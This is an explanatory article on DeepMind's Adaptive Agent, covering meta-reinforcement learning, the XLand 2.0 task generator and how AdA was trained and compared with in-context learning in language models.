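# DeepMind's Adaptive Agent: in-context adaptation learned by reinforcement, and how it compares with in-context learning in language models

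## Background: reinforcement learning, memory and learning without changing weights

The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, is a neural network that plays games in a simulated three-dimensional world. The AI laboratory DeepMind presented it in January 2023, after training it from scratch, by trial and error, on a pool of billions of computer-generated tasks. On a task that was not in its training, AdA usually does better on its second attempt than on its first, and better again after a few more, without being retrained between attempts. Each attempt lasts less than a minute. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks and found that both improved at about the same pace.

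Large language models have what looks like much the same ability, since they can often do a new task when given a few worked examples in the prompt, also without retraining. Whether the two abilities are the same depends on how each arises, and AdA acquires its ability through reinforcement learning.

### Policies, rewards and memory

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into probabilities for its next action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Designers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

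In the simplest case, the observation contains everything that matters, as a chessboard does. Often it contains only part of it, which researchers call partial observability. A player who looks through a first-person camera cannot see behind a wall, and in many of AdA's tasks some of the rules of the game are hidden as well. The agent then needs a memory because, as *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains, the best action depends on the history of what the agent has observed, or on an adequate summary of that history.

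A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the strengths of the connections between its units. Training sets them through a very large number of small corrections, and they stay fixed when training stops. The activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input. They change with every new input and are lost unless something stores them. Stored activations serve as the network's memory. A recurrent network passes a set of activations, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. A transformer, the design behind both AdA and today's language models, keeps activations from earlier steps and draws on them through a mechanism called attention. In-context adaptation is improvement at a task that comes from what the network's memory now holds, while its weights stay fixed.

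A small example shows how training can produce a policy that learns without changing its weights, even though nobody programs it to. A machine has two levers. One pays a coin nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, and a coin toss before each game of 100 pulls decides which is which. A policy without memory averages 50 coins a game whatever its weights are, because any fixed preference for one lever is wrong in half of the games. A policy that remembers the first pull and its result can stay with a lever that paid and switch away from one that did not. This raises the expected payment on the second pull from 0.5 to 0.82 coins (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Remembering more pulls brings the expected payment per pull close to 0.9.

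Over thousands of such games, weights that make the next pull depend on the remembered results get more reward than weights that don't, so reinforcement learning favours them. The weights end up storing a way of finding the good lever, while its location in any particular game is held only in the activations. This depends on the games being varied. If the left lever were always the good one, training would write "pull left" into the weights and the agent wouldn't need to remember results.

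### The objective

AdA's training measures time in two units. A trial is one attempt at a task, after which the environment returns to its starting state. An episode is a run of *k* trials on the same task, after which the agent's memory starts again from blank. (Some papers use the two words the other way round.) If each trial lasts *T* steps, the aim of training is to find the weights θ that maximise

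$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p(m)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{kT-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid h_t),$$

where *m* is a task drawn from the training distribution *p*, *r* is reward, and *h* is the whole history of the episode so far: every observation, action and reward since its first step. In words: draw a task, let the policy play all *k* trials, add up the discounted rewards, and average over tasks and over chance. Researchers call training of this kind meta-reinforcement learning. Beck and colleagues describe it as two loops, an outer one that changes the weights across tasks and an inner one that adapts to the task at hand. In this design the inner loop has no code of its own. It is whatever the trained network does with its history.

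The formula has no term for learning, but maximizing it encourages learning because it sums reward over all the trials. An action in the first trial that reveals a hidden rule can increase reward in the second, third and fourth, and those later gains count toward the action's value.

That only works if the memory persists between trials. If it is reset, the policy starts each trial without anything it learned in earlier ones. Training must also count rewards from later trials. If it kept the memory but stopped counting rewards at the end of each trial, the policy would still learn to use facts it had stumbled on earlier, but it would have no reason to give up reward in the first trial to discover them. The Adaptive Agents Team therefore kept the memory throughout the episode and applied the same discounting across trial boundaries. The value of a discovery still depends on γ. AdA's longest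 trials last 300 steps, and a reward 300 steps away counts for 74% of its value if γ is 0.999 but only 5% if γ is 0.99.

Beck and colleagues write the objective so that designers can leave rewards from the first few trials out of the sum. This encourages bolder exploration, because failures in those trials don't lower the total. AdA was trained on every reward in the episode, including those from the first trial.

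The history must also include the rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward can go to the training algorithm alone, which uses it to correct the weights. Once the weights are frozen, the reward can affect the policy's behavior only through its input. A policy that remembers pulling the left lever, but has no input showing whether a reward followed, has learned nothing about whether to pull it again. AdA's input at each step therefore includes the previous action and the reward that followed it.

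### Two papers from 2016

The recipe is older than AdA. Two groups published it in November 2016, one at Berkeley and OpenAI, the other at DeepMind.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted in *RL²* that the game-playing programs of the time learned slowly. The best results on Atari games took tens of thousands of plays of each game, or almost 40 days of continuous play, while the human player in the comparison had practised for two hours. They attributed the gap largely to the lack of a prior, because the programs had to rebuild their knowledge of the world from scratch each time. They therefore used a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to learn a fast one, hence the "squared" in the name. The policy was a recurrent network. At every step it received the observation, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marked the end of an attempt, and its hidden state carried over between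 attempts at the same task.

Their simplest test was the multi-armed bandit, a machine like the one above but with more levers ("arms") and unknown odds on each. With ten arms, randomly drawn odds and 100 pulls per machine, the trained network collected an average of 83.5 coins over 1,000 new machines. Random pulling averaged 49.9, and a player who knew the best arm in advance would average about 91. Duan and colleagues also tested an approximate form of the Gittins index, a method statisticians designed for this kind of problem, and supplied it with the true distribution of odds. It averaged 82.8, so the network, which started with no bandit theory, had learned a procedure that worked about as well.

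It did less well on the hardest version, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it collected 438.9 coins against 463.7 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network design to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it performed as well as that method. The network could therefore represent the better procedure, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. A meta-trained agent's performance within an episode thus depends on how well the outer training went as well as on the size of its memory.

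In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind built on 2001 work by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues, who had trained recurrent networks on families of prediction problems and given them the correct answer to the previous question at each step. The DeepMind group replaced the correct answer with the last action and its reward, and tested the network with its weights frozen. When they removed only the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance, even on a two-lever machine where one lever gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%.

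Their most telling bandit task has eleven arms and allows five pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1, and the position of the good arm changes from game to game. The eleventh arm never pays more than 1, but the amount identifies the good arm: 0.2 means arm two, 0.3 means arm three, and so on. On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others pays 1.4. The trained network still pulled the eleventh arm first, then took 5 on each remaining pull. This strategy earns an average of 20.55 per game, compared with 11 for trying the ordinary arms one by one and staying with the good one if it turns up. The network had learned to give up immediate reward for information, although its training objective counted only reward.

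Two further results from Wang and colleagues show how much the inner learning procedure can differ from the outer one. On bandits whose odds shifted during play, the network behaved as if it raised its own learning rate when the odds moved quickly and lowered it when they moved slowly. Its weights were fixed during play, so it must have acquired this ability in training. The inner procedure also carried over assumptions from its training tasks. Networks trained on pairs of levers with linked odds, where a good left lever implies a bad right one, did worse on levers with independent odds than a network trained on independent odds.

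A policy with memory is trivially a reinforcement learning algorithm in how it functions. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that both take in a history of interaction and put out an action. A stronger claim is that the network carries out a recognisable learning procedure internally as it processes its history. Moeini and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, while *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as the only plausible explanation for agents that solve new tasks with fixed weights. Improvement on a new task does not by itself establish the stronger claim, because a network could also improve by working out which of its training tasks the new one resembles.

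The early systems did well mainly on tasks close to their training tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey of the work leading to AdA, collects results in which RL² improved slightly at first on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, then hardly at all. AdA kept the 2016 objective but increased the scale, with a transformer in place of the small recurrent network and a vastly larger pool of tasks.

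### In-context learning in language models

The vocabulary for in-context learning in language models comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3. OpenAI had trained this model, which has 175 billion weights, to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, mostly from the web. The paper describes that training as an outer loop in which the model picks up a broad set of skills. It uses the term in-context learning for the inner loop, which takes place later, while the trained model reads a prompt. The prompt contains an instruction, some examples, or both, and the model continues the text without any change to its weights.

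One prompt given to GPT-3 contained pairs of sentences labelled "Poor English input" and "Good English output". The first pair corrected "I eated the purple berries" to "I ate the purple berries". A later pair gave the faulty sentence "Janet broke Bill on the finger" and left the correction blank, and GPT-3 filled in "Janet broke Bill's finger". Nobody had trained the model to correct grammar, but the pattern in the prompt was enough to establish the task.

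More examples tend to help, much as more trials help AdA. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as fit in the prompt. Brown and colleagues wrote that their terms left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch while processing the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

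Their two-loop picture is still the standard one, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) repeats it almost unchanged. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) makes the same distinction between learning in context and learning "in weights". It treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which concept lies behind the prompt, and some researchers extend this interpretation to agents like AdA.

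In both cases, slow training sets the weights, and fast improvement happens in the activations. The outer loop rewarded GPT-3 for predicting human text well and AdA for succeeding at tasks. A person chose the examples in GPT-3's prompt, whereas AdA has to produce its own by acting, including the failures. Researchers have since begun to mix the two approaches by giving a frozen language model a written record of its earlier attempts, each with the reward it earned. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) classes the result as closer to in-context learning than to reinforcement learning, which suggests that putting rewards in the prompt is not enough to make a model learn from them.

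Is AdA's improvement over a few trials the same ability as a language model's in-context learning, or a different ability that produces similar behaviour? Has the outer training of either system produced a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it internally searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents?

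## XLand 2.0: the tasks the agent had to adapt to

In the two-lever game, a player only has to find out which lever gives the reward. AdA's tasks also vary in their terrain, objects, goals, and some of the rules by which objects turn into other objects. What AdA learned to do within an episode depended on how DeepMind generated this variety.

All the tasks take place in an environment called XLand. A task combines a world, a game and sometimes other players, called co-players. The world is the terrain, with the objects and players in their starting positions. The game sets a goal for each player. A goal is a predicate, a statement about the current state of the world that is either true or false, such as "the player is holding a black cube". The player receives reward on every frame in which its goal is true and none otherwise, even if it is close to the goal. A player therefore gets more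 reward if it reaches its goal sooner. For example, picking up the cube with fifteen seconds left and holding it until the end gives three times as much reward as picking it up with five seconds left.

### XLand 1.0 and Alchemy

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version of XLand. Its worlds consisted of floor tiles and ramps at different heights, with more than 10^16 possible layouts on a nine-by-nine grid. Up to three players shared a world for two minutes. Goals could join several predicates with "and" and "or". DeepMind's blog post *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) gives the example of being near a purple cube or putting a yellow sphere on a red floor. Hide and seek needs only two goals, one for seeing the opponent and one for staying out of the opponent's sight.

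The physical laws of this environment were the same in every task, and each player could read its own goal. Only the layout of the world and the behavior of the other players were unknown in advance. A skilled enough agent might therefore succeed at a new task on its first attempt, and Stooke and colleagues trained and tested their agents to do this. The agents did not even receive the reward as an input.

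*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), another DeepMind environment, did have hidden laws. It is a video game in which the player dips stones into coloured potions to make the stones more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron for points. A hidden "chemistry", one of 167,424 possible, determines what each potion does to a stone. The chemistry stays the same for the ten one-minute trials of an episode and changes for the next episode, so a player who works it out in the first trial can use it in the other nine.

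Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on this game and gave it its previous action and reward as inputs, as DeepMind later did with AdA. It averaged 156.2 points an episode. A crude program that picked a stone and applied potions at random until the stone reached its top value averaged 145.7. A program that tracked every chemistry still possible and searched for the best moves averaged 284.4. The transformer's score was less than a tenth of the way from the first program's to the second's. It did no better (155.4) on a symbolic version of the game that required no vision or movement, so it had failed to learn the hidden structure rather than the 3D controls. Alchemy inspired the new rules in XLand 2.0, and its result gave DeepMind little reason to expect that the 2016 method would work unchanged in a richer world.

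### Production rules

XLand 2.0 adds production rules, each with a condition and a list of objects to create. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and the objects on the list appear. Suppose the condition is near(yellow sphere, black cube) and the list contains a purple pyramid. When a player carries the sphere to within a metre of the cube, both disappear and a purple pyramid appears. If the list is empty, the two objects just disappear. The rules stay the same through all the trials of an episode but may differ in the next task.

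The vocabulary is small. Objects come in four shapes (wall, cube, sphere and pyramid) and three colours (black, purple and yellow). Goals and conditions use four relations:

- touching: the two objects are in contact.
- near: they are at most one metre apart.
- hold: a player is holding the object.
- see: a player can see the object, or, between two objects, nothing blocks the straight line from one to the other.

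Any of these can also be negated. XLand 2.0 drops the "and" and "or" of the first version, because a set of rules can replace them by requiring the player to do things in sequence or by offering several ways to get the same object.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team estimated that these parts allow at least 10^40 different tasks, assuming at most five rules, each creating up to three objects, and at most 20 objects in the world. A rough count shows why the number is so large. Four shapes in three colours make twelve kinds of object. With the seven predicates the team assumed, there are about a thousand possible conditions (7 × 12 × 12). Each condition can be paired with any of 455 lists of up to three objects, which gives more than 450,000 possible rules. Choosing five of them gives over 10^26 combinations, not counting the choices of goal,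 starting objects and what to hide.

Many of these tasks are near-duplicates, since swapping two colours throughout a task produces one that counts as new. AdA's training also covered only a tiny part of the space. For the main single-player version, the team drew a pool of 25 billion tasks in advance by pairing 500,000 games, each a different combination of goal and rules, with 50,000 landscapes, called worlds.

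### How the generator makes a task

The generator starts with the goal and then adds obstacles. It builds a single-player task in five steps, shown here with an invented example.

1. It draws a goal at random. Say the player must hold a yellow pyramid.
2. It adds between one and four rules that the player has to trigger in order. With two rules, the chain might be near(black cube, purple pyramid) → black sphere, purple cube, followed by touching(black sphere, purple cube) → yellow pyramid.
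3. It places the ingredients of the first rule in the world, here a black cube and a purple pyramid. It adds up to ten distractors, which are objects that play no part in the chain or the goal. One of them might be a yellow wall.
4. It adds dead-end rules. These use up distractors or objects that the player needs, and create only more distractors. An example is near(black cube, yellow wall) → yellow sphere. If the world has only one black cube, a player who triggers this rule can no longer start the chain, and the trial is lost.
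5. It chooses at random which information about the rules to hide, and how.

Without dead ends, a player could do reasonably well by knocking everything together until something useful appeared. With them, careless experiments have a price.

The generator can hide information in three ways. Applied to the second rule of the chain above, they look like this:

| What the generator hides | What the player can still read |
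|---|---|
| The whole rule | A rule exists |
| An object, here the black sphere | touching(?1, purple cube) → yellow pyramid |
| The relation in the condition | ?1(black sphere, purple cube) → yellow pyramid |

A hidden object has the same number in every rule of the task, so the player can tell that the first rule creates the unknown object that the second rule requires. The player can then plan around that object without knowing what it is.

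For tasks with a co-player, the generator takes a single-player game and replaces some references to the first player with references to the second. Both players get the same goal, but the generator hides information from each separately, so one may know a rule that the other has to discover or learn by watching. DeepMind trained a separate version of AdA on an even mix of one-player and two-player tasks.

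### Time limits and observations

Each task has a fixed trial length of between 10 and 40 seconds, and reaching the goal doesn't end a trial early. The simulation runs at 30 frames a second and AdA observes every fourth frame, so a trial has 75 to 300 steps. Each reset returns the objects to the same places, and only the direction the player faces is random. In training, the number of trials *k* ranged from 1 to 6, so the longest episodes took four minutes.

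The reset makes dead ends useful to a learner because it restores the objects the player destroyed, while the player still remembers how it destroyed them.

At each step AdA receives a first-person colour image of 72 by 96 pixels, with no map or view from above. It also receives the state of its "hand" (whether it is holding something, how far away and how firmly), its previous action and the reward that followed. Six numbers encode the goal: whether it contains a "not", which relation it uses, and the shape and colour of each of two objects. A larger block of numbers encodes up to 16 production rules, with special codes for the hidden parts. The remaining inputs are the time left in the current trial, the time until the last trial begins, the length of a trial and the number of trials remaining, which is given only as "more than five" when it exceeds five.

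In XLand 2.0, AdA always has a description of the goal and must find out how to achieve it, whereas in the lever games of 2016 the player had to find out what earned reward. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), an open-source set of simpler grid worlds, borrows XLand's system of rules and goals but hides both from the agent.

### A worked example: Wrong Pair Disappears

In one of the hand-designed test tasks, called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube, and the world doesn't contain one. The player can read that two rules exist but nothing about what they do. In the notation above, they have this form:

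- touching(?1, ?2) → black cube
- touching(?3, ?2) → nothing

One pair of objects makes the cube, while the other pair vanishes, removing an object needed to make it. The terrain makes the task harder because it limits visibility and has drops that the player can go down but not back up.

An easier variant of the task shows the player the two lines exactly as they appear here, but even a perfect player can fail the first trial. In a simplified world with one copy of each of the three objects, there are three possible pairs, of which one makes the cube, one vanishes and one does nothing. The player can't tell which is which, so its first attempt has a 1/3 chance of making the cube and a 1/3 chance of ruining the trial. In the remaining third of cases nothing happens, and the player can try again with even odds. The best possible chance of success on the first trial is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 ×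 1/2, or one half, regardless of training.

In the second trial, a player with a memory can succeed every time if it is quick enough. Suppose objects A and B vanished in the first trial. Then either A and C or B and C must make the cube, and choosing the wrong pair does no harm. From the third trial on, the player can go straight to the right pair.

In the full version, the player also has to discover that touching matters and that one of the rules leads to a dead end. In one run shown in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, AdA hit the dead end in its first trial and scored 0. In the second, after 20 seconds of experience, it made the cube and scored 13. In the third, it found a more rewarding way to do so and scored 16. The team chose this run as an illustration, but AdA's average score on the task also rose with the number of trials. With eight trials, it came close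 to the average score of an agent whose weights the team had tuned on the test tasks.

AdA scored 0 in the failed first trial, the same score it would have received for standing still, so it could not have identified the bad pair from the reward. It had to use the camera images, which showed two objects meeting and disappearing.

### Why hidden rules require adaptation

The team built four tasks, the Same Signature set, to isolate this effect. They share the same world, objects, goal and number of fully hidden rules, so AdA's inputs on the first step are the same in all four. Their solutions differ, so, as with the two levers, no policy that ignores its experience can be right for all of them. In one task, the player only has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another, it has to trigger three rules. In a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. In the last, the player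 must first destroy a black sphere by going near it. Otherwise, the sphere and the yellow cube that the player needs will destroy each other as soon as nothing stands between them.

A first trial can reveal the terrain as well as hidden rules. AdA starts each episode without knowing the terrain, and it can use a later trial to take a better route. Some of the hand-designed tasks have no production rules. In one, the player has to find a cube at the end of a long winding path, and a second trial helps only because the player may remember the way. Other tasks show every rule from the start. A rising score across trials can therefore come from a discovered rule, a remembered route or better handling of the objects, and an average over many tasks mixes all of these.

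## How the Adaptive Agent was trained

The single-player version of AdA has 353 million weights, 169 million of them in its transformer. DeepMind trained it without recordings of human play. Transformers had rarely worked well for agents that gather their own data as they learn, and the small one that played Alchemy had barely beaten a crude program. The Adaptive Agents Team therefore combined the 2016 objective with a stronger learning algorithm, an automatic way of choosing tasks and a smaller network as a teacher. The team then changed these parts one at a time to see how much each mattered.

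### One time step through the network

At each step, small networks first turn AdA's inputs into lists of numbers. One reduces the camera image to 256 numbers, a second turns the description of the production rules into 256 more, and a third turns the goal into eight. Another network combines these with the remaining inputs into a single vector of 1,536 numbers.

This vector enters AdA's Transformer-XL, a kind of transformer, which has six layers called blocks. Each block has an attention mechanism, which compares the current vector with the ones the block has stored from the previous 300 steps and adds a mixture of them to the current vector, weighting the best matches most heavily. The block then transforms the result and passes it to the next block.

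Three hundred steps last 40 seconds, only as long as the longest single trial. Older information can still reach the output by passing through successive blocks. A vector stored in the second block contains what the first block gathered from the previous 300 steps, a vector stored in the third block reaches back another 300, and so on. Six blocks therefore give a theoretical reach of 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps, or four minutes, which is also the length of the longest training episodes. But the network can use information from the first minute in the fourth only if it has carried that information forward in the activations of the steps between.

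The transformer's output goes to two small networks called heads. The policy head assigns probabilities to the options in each of six groups of actions, and AdA's next action combines one option drawn from each group. The value head predicts the total discounted reward still to come. The training algorithm depends on this prediction, but AdA doesn't use it to choose actions.

### Muesli, the learning algorithm

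A reward often arrives long after the action that made it possible. If AdA triggers a rule and is rewarded for picking up the resulting cube ten seconds later, training has to make both actions more likely. AdA's training does this with Muesli, an algorithm that Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) developed mainly on Atari games.

The central quantity in Muesli is the advantage of an action. This is the discounted reward expected after taking the action, minus the discounted reward expected if the policy just continues as usual. To estimate it, Muesli attaches a small recurrent network, called the model, to the output of the transformer. Given a sequence of actions, the model predicts the rewards, values and action probabilities that will follow. It doesn't predict images. AdA's model covers the current step and the next four, and training reduces three errors at every step *t*:

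$$\mathcal{L}_r=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\left(\hat r_i-r_{t+i}\right)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_v=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\left(\hat v_i-G_{t+i}\right)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_\pi=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^{\text{CMPO}}_{t+i}\,\|\,\hat\pi_i\right).$$

A hat marks a prediction made at step *t* about the situation *i* steps later. The first error is the gap between predicted and actual rewards. The second is the gap between the predicted value and *G*, an estimate made by adding up the rewards AdA received over the following steps and a predicted value for the time after them. A correction called Retrace accounts for the data coming from a slightly older policy. The third error pulls the predicted action probabilities toward those of an improved policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical.

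The improved policy comes from a formula:

$$\pi^{\text{CMPO}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\,\exp\big(\mathrm{clip}(A(a),-c,c)\big).$$

The target policy starts from the prior, which is roughly the current policy, and raises the probability of actions with a high advantage *A* while lowering that of the others. Clipping keeps the advantage between −*c* and *c*, and Hessel and colleagues set *c* to 1. Suppose one of two actions has a prior probability of 27% and an advantage of 1, while the other has an advantage of −1. The target probability of the first action is then 73%. No advantage estimate can produce a larger shift in one update, so a badly wrong estimate does limited damage. Muesli also includes a more traditional term that directly raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

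The model lets the algorithm estimate the advantage of actions AdA didn't take. For each action, the algorithm adds the predicted reward to the discounted value predicted for the next step. Training the model also improves the network beneath it. On 57 Atari games, Hessel and colleagues found that scores fell when they trained the model to predict only one step ahead instead of five, even though the policy update used only the one-step predictions. The longer predictions must have helped by changing what the shared layers represent.

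A Muesli agent draws its actions directly from the policy head, without first using its model to search through sequences of actions. Its median score on Atari was 1,041% of the human level, against 1,047% for MuZero, a DeepMind system that does search. On a small Go board, search gave better results. AdA also acts without search, so any planning it does must happen inside the network.

### No-op filtering

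Most tasks drawn at random from a pool of 25 billion are poor training material. If AdA never reaches the goal, all its actions earn the same reward of zero, and if it reaches the goal quickly every time, it has little left to improve. The team tried two automatic curricula, which keep choosing tasks near the limit of AdA's ability.

No-op filtering extends a method from XLand 1.0. Stooke and colleagues had admitted a task for training only if their agent did clearly better on it than a policy that acted at random, without already doing too well. AdA's filter uses a "no-op" policy, which does nothing, as the comparison. AdA and the no-op policy each play ten separate single trials of a candidate task, and none of this play counts as training. With scores written as fractions of the trial's duration, the filter admits the task if all four of these conditions hold:

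1. The no-op policy never scores above 1.1.
2. AdA scores 0.4 or more in at most five of its ten trials.
3. AdA beats the best no-op score by at least 0.01 in at least one trial, or falls at least 0.01 below the worst no-op score in at least three.
4. AdA's best and worst scores differ by at least 0.01.

The limit in the first condition seems too high to exclude any task, since a player can't earn reward for longer than the trial lasts. Tasks can therefore qualify even when the goal is met from the start and the player can only undo it. Doing nothing would earn full reward in such a task, which qualifies because AdA earns less.

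As an invented example, suppose the no-op policy scores 0 in all ten trials of a task. If AdA also scores 0 every time, the task fails the third condition. If AdA scores 0.6 in seven trials, the task fails the second. If AdA scores 0 in eight trials and 0.3 in two, the task passes. AdA then plays it for 30 episodes, each with the full number of trials, and learns from all of them.

The filter evaluates tasks on single trials, so it measures what AdA can do before it has had a chance to adapt. It would reject a task that AdA always fails on the first attempt but could solve on the second using what it had found out, even though such a task would be ideal practice for adaptation.

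### Prioritised level replay

The second curriculum keeps an archive of useful tasks and returns to them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced the method ("level" is another word for a task), and AdA uses a modified form of the version that Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, proposed. It repeats the following procedure:

1. With probability 0.2, draw a task from the archive, which holds up to 1,000. AdA trains on it for 30 trials, and the task receives an updated score.
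2. Otherwise, draw a new task from the pool. AdA plays it without learning from it, and the task receives its first score.
3. If the new task scores higher than the lowest-scoring task in the archive, add it. If the archive is now too large, remove the task with the lowest score.

Training selects archived tasks mostly by their scores, but gives a fifth of the weight to how long ago AdA last played each task. A task's score changes only when AdA plays it, so without this weighting an outdated score could persist indefinitely.

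The score comes from errors in AdA's value predictions. At each step, the error is

$$\left|\,r_t+\gamma\,\hat v_{t+1}-\hat v_t\,\right|,$$

the amount by which the reward just received, plus the discounted value predicted at the next step, differs from the value predicted a moment earlier. If AdA expects little reward and then a cube unexpectedly appears, the predicted value jumps and the error is large. The team averaged this error over the last trial of the episode only. Surprises in early trials are a normal part of exploring, whereas a large error in the last trial suggests that AdA is still handling the task badly after its chance to adapt. In the team's tests, using the last trial also worked better than using the first trial or the average of all of them.

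Episodes with few trials tend to end with larger errors, and would fill the archive if the method compared raw averages. It therefore subtracts the recent mean error μ for the same trial number *k*, and divides by the standard deviation σ:

$$f_k=\frac{\tilde f_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\tilde f_k$ is the average error in trial *k*, the last one. The table follows an archive with room for only three tasks, which starts with A at 1.9, B at 0.8 and C at 0.3. All the numbers are invented.

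| Event | Score | Archive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AdA tries new task D, which has three trials | (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.04 = 1.0 | A 1.9, D 1.0, B 0.8 |
| AdA tries new task E, which has one trial | (0.16 − 0.18) / 0.05 = −0.4 | A 1.9, D 1.0, B 0.8 |
| AdA trains on A, and its errors there shrink | A falls to 0.5 | D 1.0, B 0.8, A 0.5 |
| AdA tries new task F, which has two trials | (0.15 − 0.12) / 0.05 = 0.6 | D 1.0, B 0.8, F 0.6 |

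Task E stays out even though its raw error is larger than D's, because one-trial episodes usually end with even larger errors. Task A leaves once AdA's predictions for it become accurate.

AdA learns nothing from the new tasks it tries. Jiang and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this design, based on regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward on a task and the reward the agent gets. If a curriculum always chooses the tasks with the highest regret, and the agent and curriculum settle into an equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is as small as it can be. Adding training on randomly drawn tasks weakens this guarantee. In their experiments with mazes and racing tracks, agents trained only on archived tasks also did better on unfamiliar tasks.

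The guarantee doesn't apply to AdA. Nobody can calculate regret without knowing the best achievable reward, so practical methods use a substitute. Jiang and colleagues warned that the size of value errors, which AdA's score measures, does not generally correspond to regret.

### A smaller network as a teacher

For the first 4 billion of its 100 billion training steps, AdA also learned by distillation: it was trained to match the action probabilities of an already trained teacher network. The teacher had the same design but only 23 million transformer weights, and had learned from scratch for 25 billion steps with the same algorithm and curriculum.

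AdA chose all the actions during this phase. The teacher received the same history of observations, actions and rewards, and calculated the probabilities it would have given to each action. An extra error term then pulled AdA's predictions toward them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\mathrm{KL}\left(\tilde\pi_{t+i}\,\|\,\hat\pi_i\right),$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the teacher's policy. Because AdA was in control, it received guidance for the situations that its own mistakes led to, which a recording of the teacher playing well might never have included. After 4 billion steps the team removed this term.

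Stooke and colleagues had already trained several generations of agents in this way. They also gave the early generations a special reward for exploration, and they passed on the settings of the agents that performed best in a population. AdA's team used neither method. AdA's teacher learned from the ordinary task reward alone, so distillation brought no human knowledge of the tasks into AdA.

### Changing one part at a time

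*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares these parts in experiments with different setups. The table shows the main experiments, with the final single-player agent for reference. Sizes are in millions (M) of transformer weights unless marked otherwise.

| What the team varied | Network size | Training tasks | Curriculum | Teacher | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory design | 76M weights in total | 25 billion | No-op filtering | None | 50 billion |
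| Use of a teacher | 23M and 265M | Mix of one- and two-player tasks | Prioritised level replay | With and without | 22 billion |
| Network size | 6M to 265M | 25 billion | No-op filtering | 23M | 75 billion |
| Memory length | 23M | 200 million | No-op filtering | 23M | 25 billion |
| Final single-player agent | 169M | 25 billion | Prioritised level replay | 23M | 100 billion |

Comparisons are therefore safe only within a row. The measure is the last-trial score, which is the reward in the final trial divided by an estimate of the best achievable reward. The team took this estimate from an agent it had fine-tuned on the test tasks. It tested on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator as the training tasks, and reported the median score and the 20th percentile, which an agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of tasks.

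Most of these experiments used one training run per condition. To justify this, the team trained five copies of the 76M-weight agent from different random starting weights. The standard deviation between copies was at most 0.04 for the median score and 0.02 for the 20th percentile, considerably smaller than the differences reported in the comparisons. This supports the results for small networks, but the team didn't check whether large networks vary more from run to run.

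**Memory design.** The team compared a Transformer-XL, a plain recurrent network, and a recurrent network with attention, all of equal total size. The plain network has to compress the whole episode into a fixed-size hidden state. The version with attention also stores every eighth activation, up to 64, which gives it direct access to about the last 500 steps. The Transformer-XL did best, and the recurrent network with attention came close. The team concluded that the plain recurrent network couldn't adapt in XLand 2.0 at all.

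The hybrid's success suggests that direct access to stored moments matters more than the rest of the transformer design. But the team tested only one type of plain recurrent network, at one size, and other kinds of fixed-size memory might do better. Researchers are still developing such memories for in-context adaptation. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), for example, describes an agent that carries a fixed set of summary vectors from one stretch of experience to the next, overwriting them each time.

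**Curriculum.** Both curricula gave much higher median scores than drawing tasks uniformly from the pool, on the first trial and on later ones. Agents trained with either curriculum also needed less experience to reach a given score. Prioritised level replay beat no-op filtering, especially when the agents had many trials. When the team compared the two by computation instead of training steps, no-op filtering was slightly ahead early on and replay overtook it later. Both methods chose more complex tasks as training went on, by measures such as the number of rules, although neither method selects tasks by complexity.

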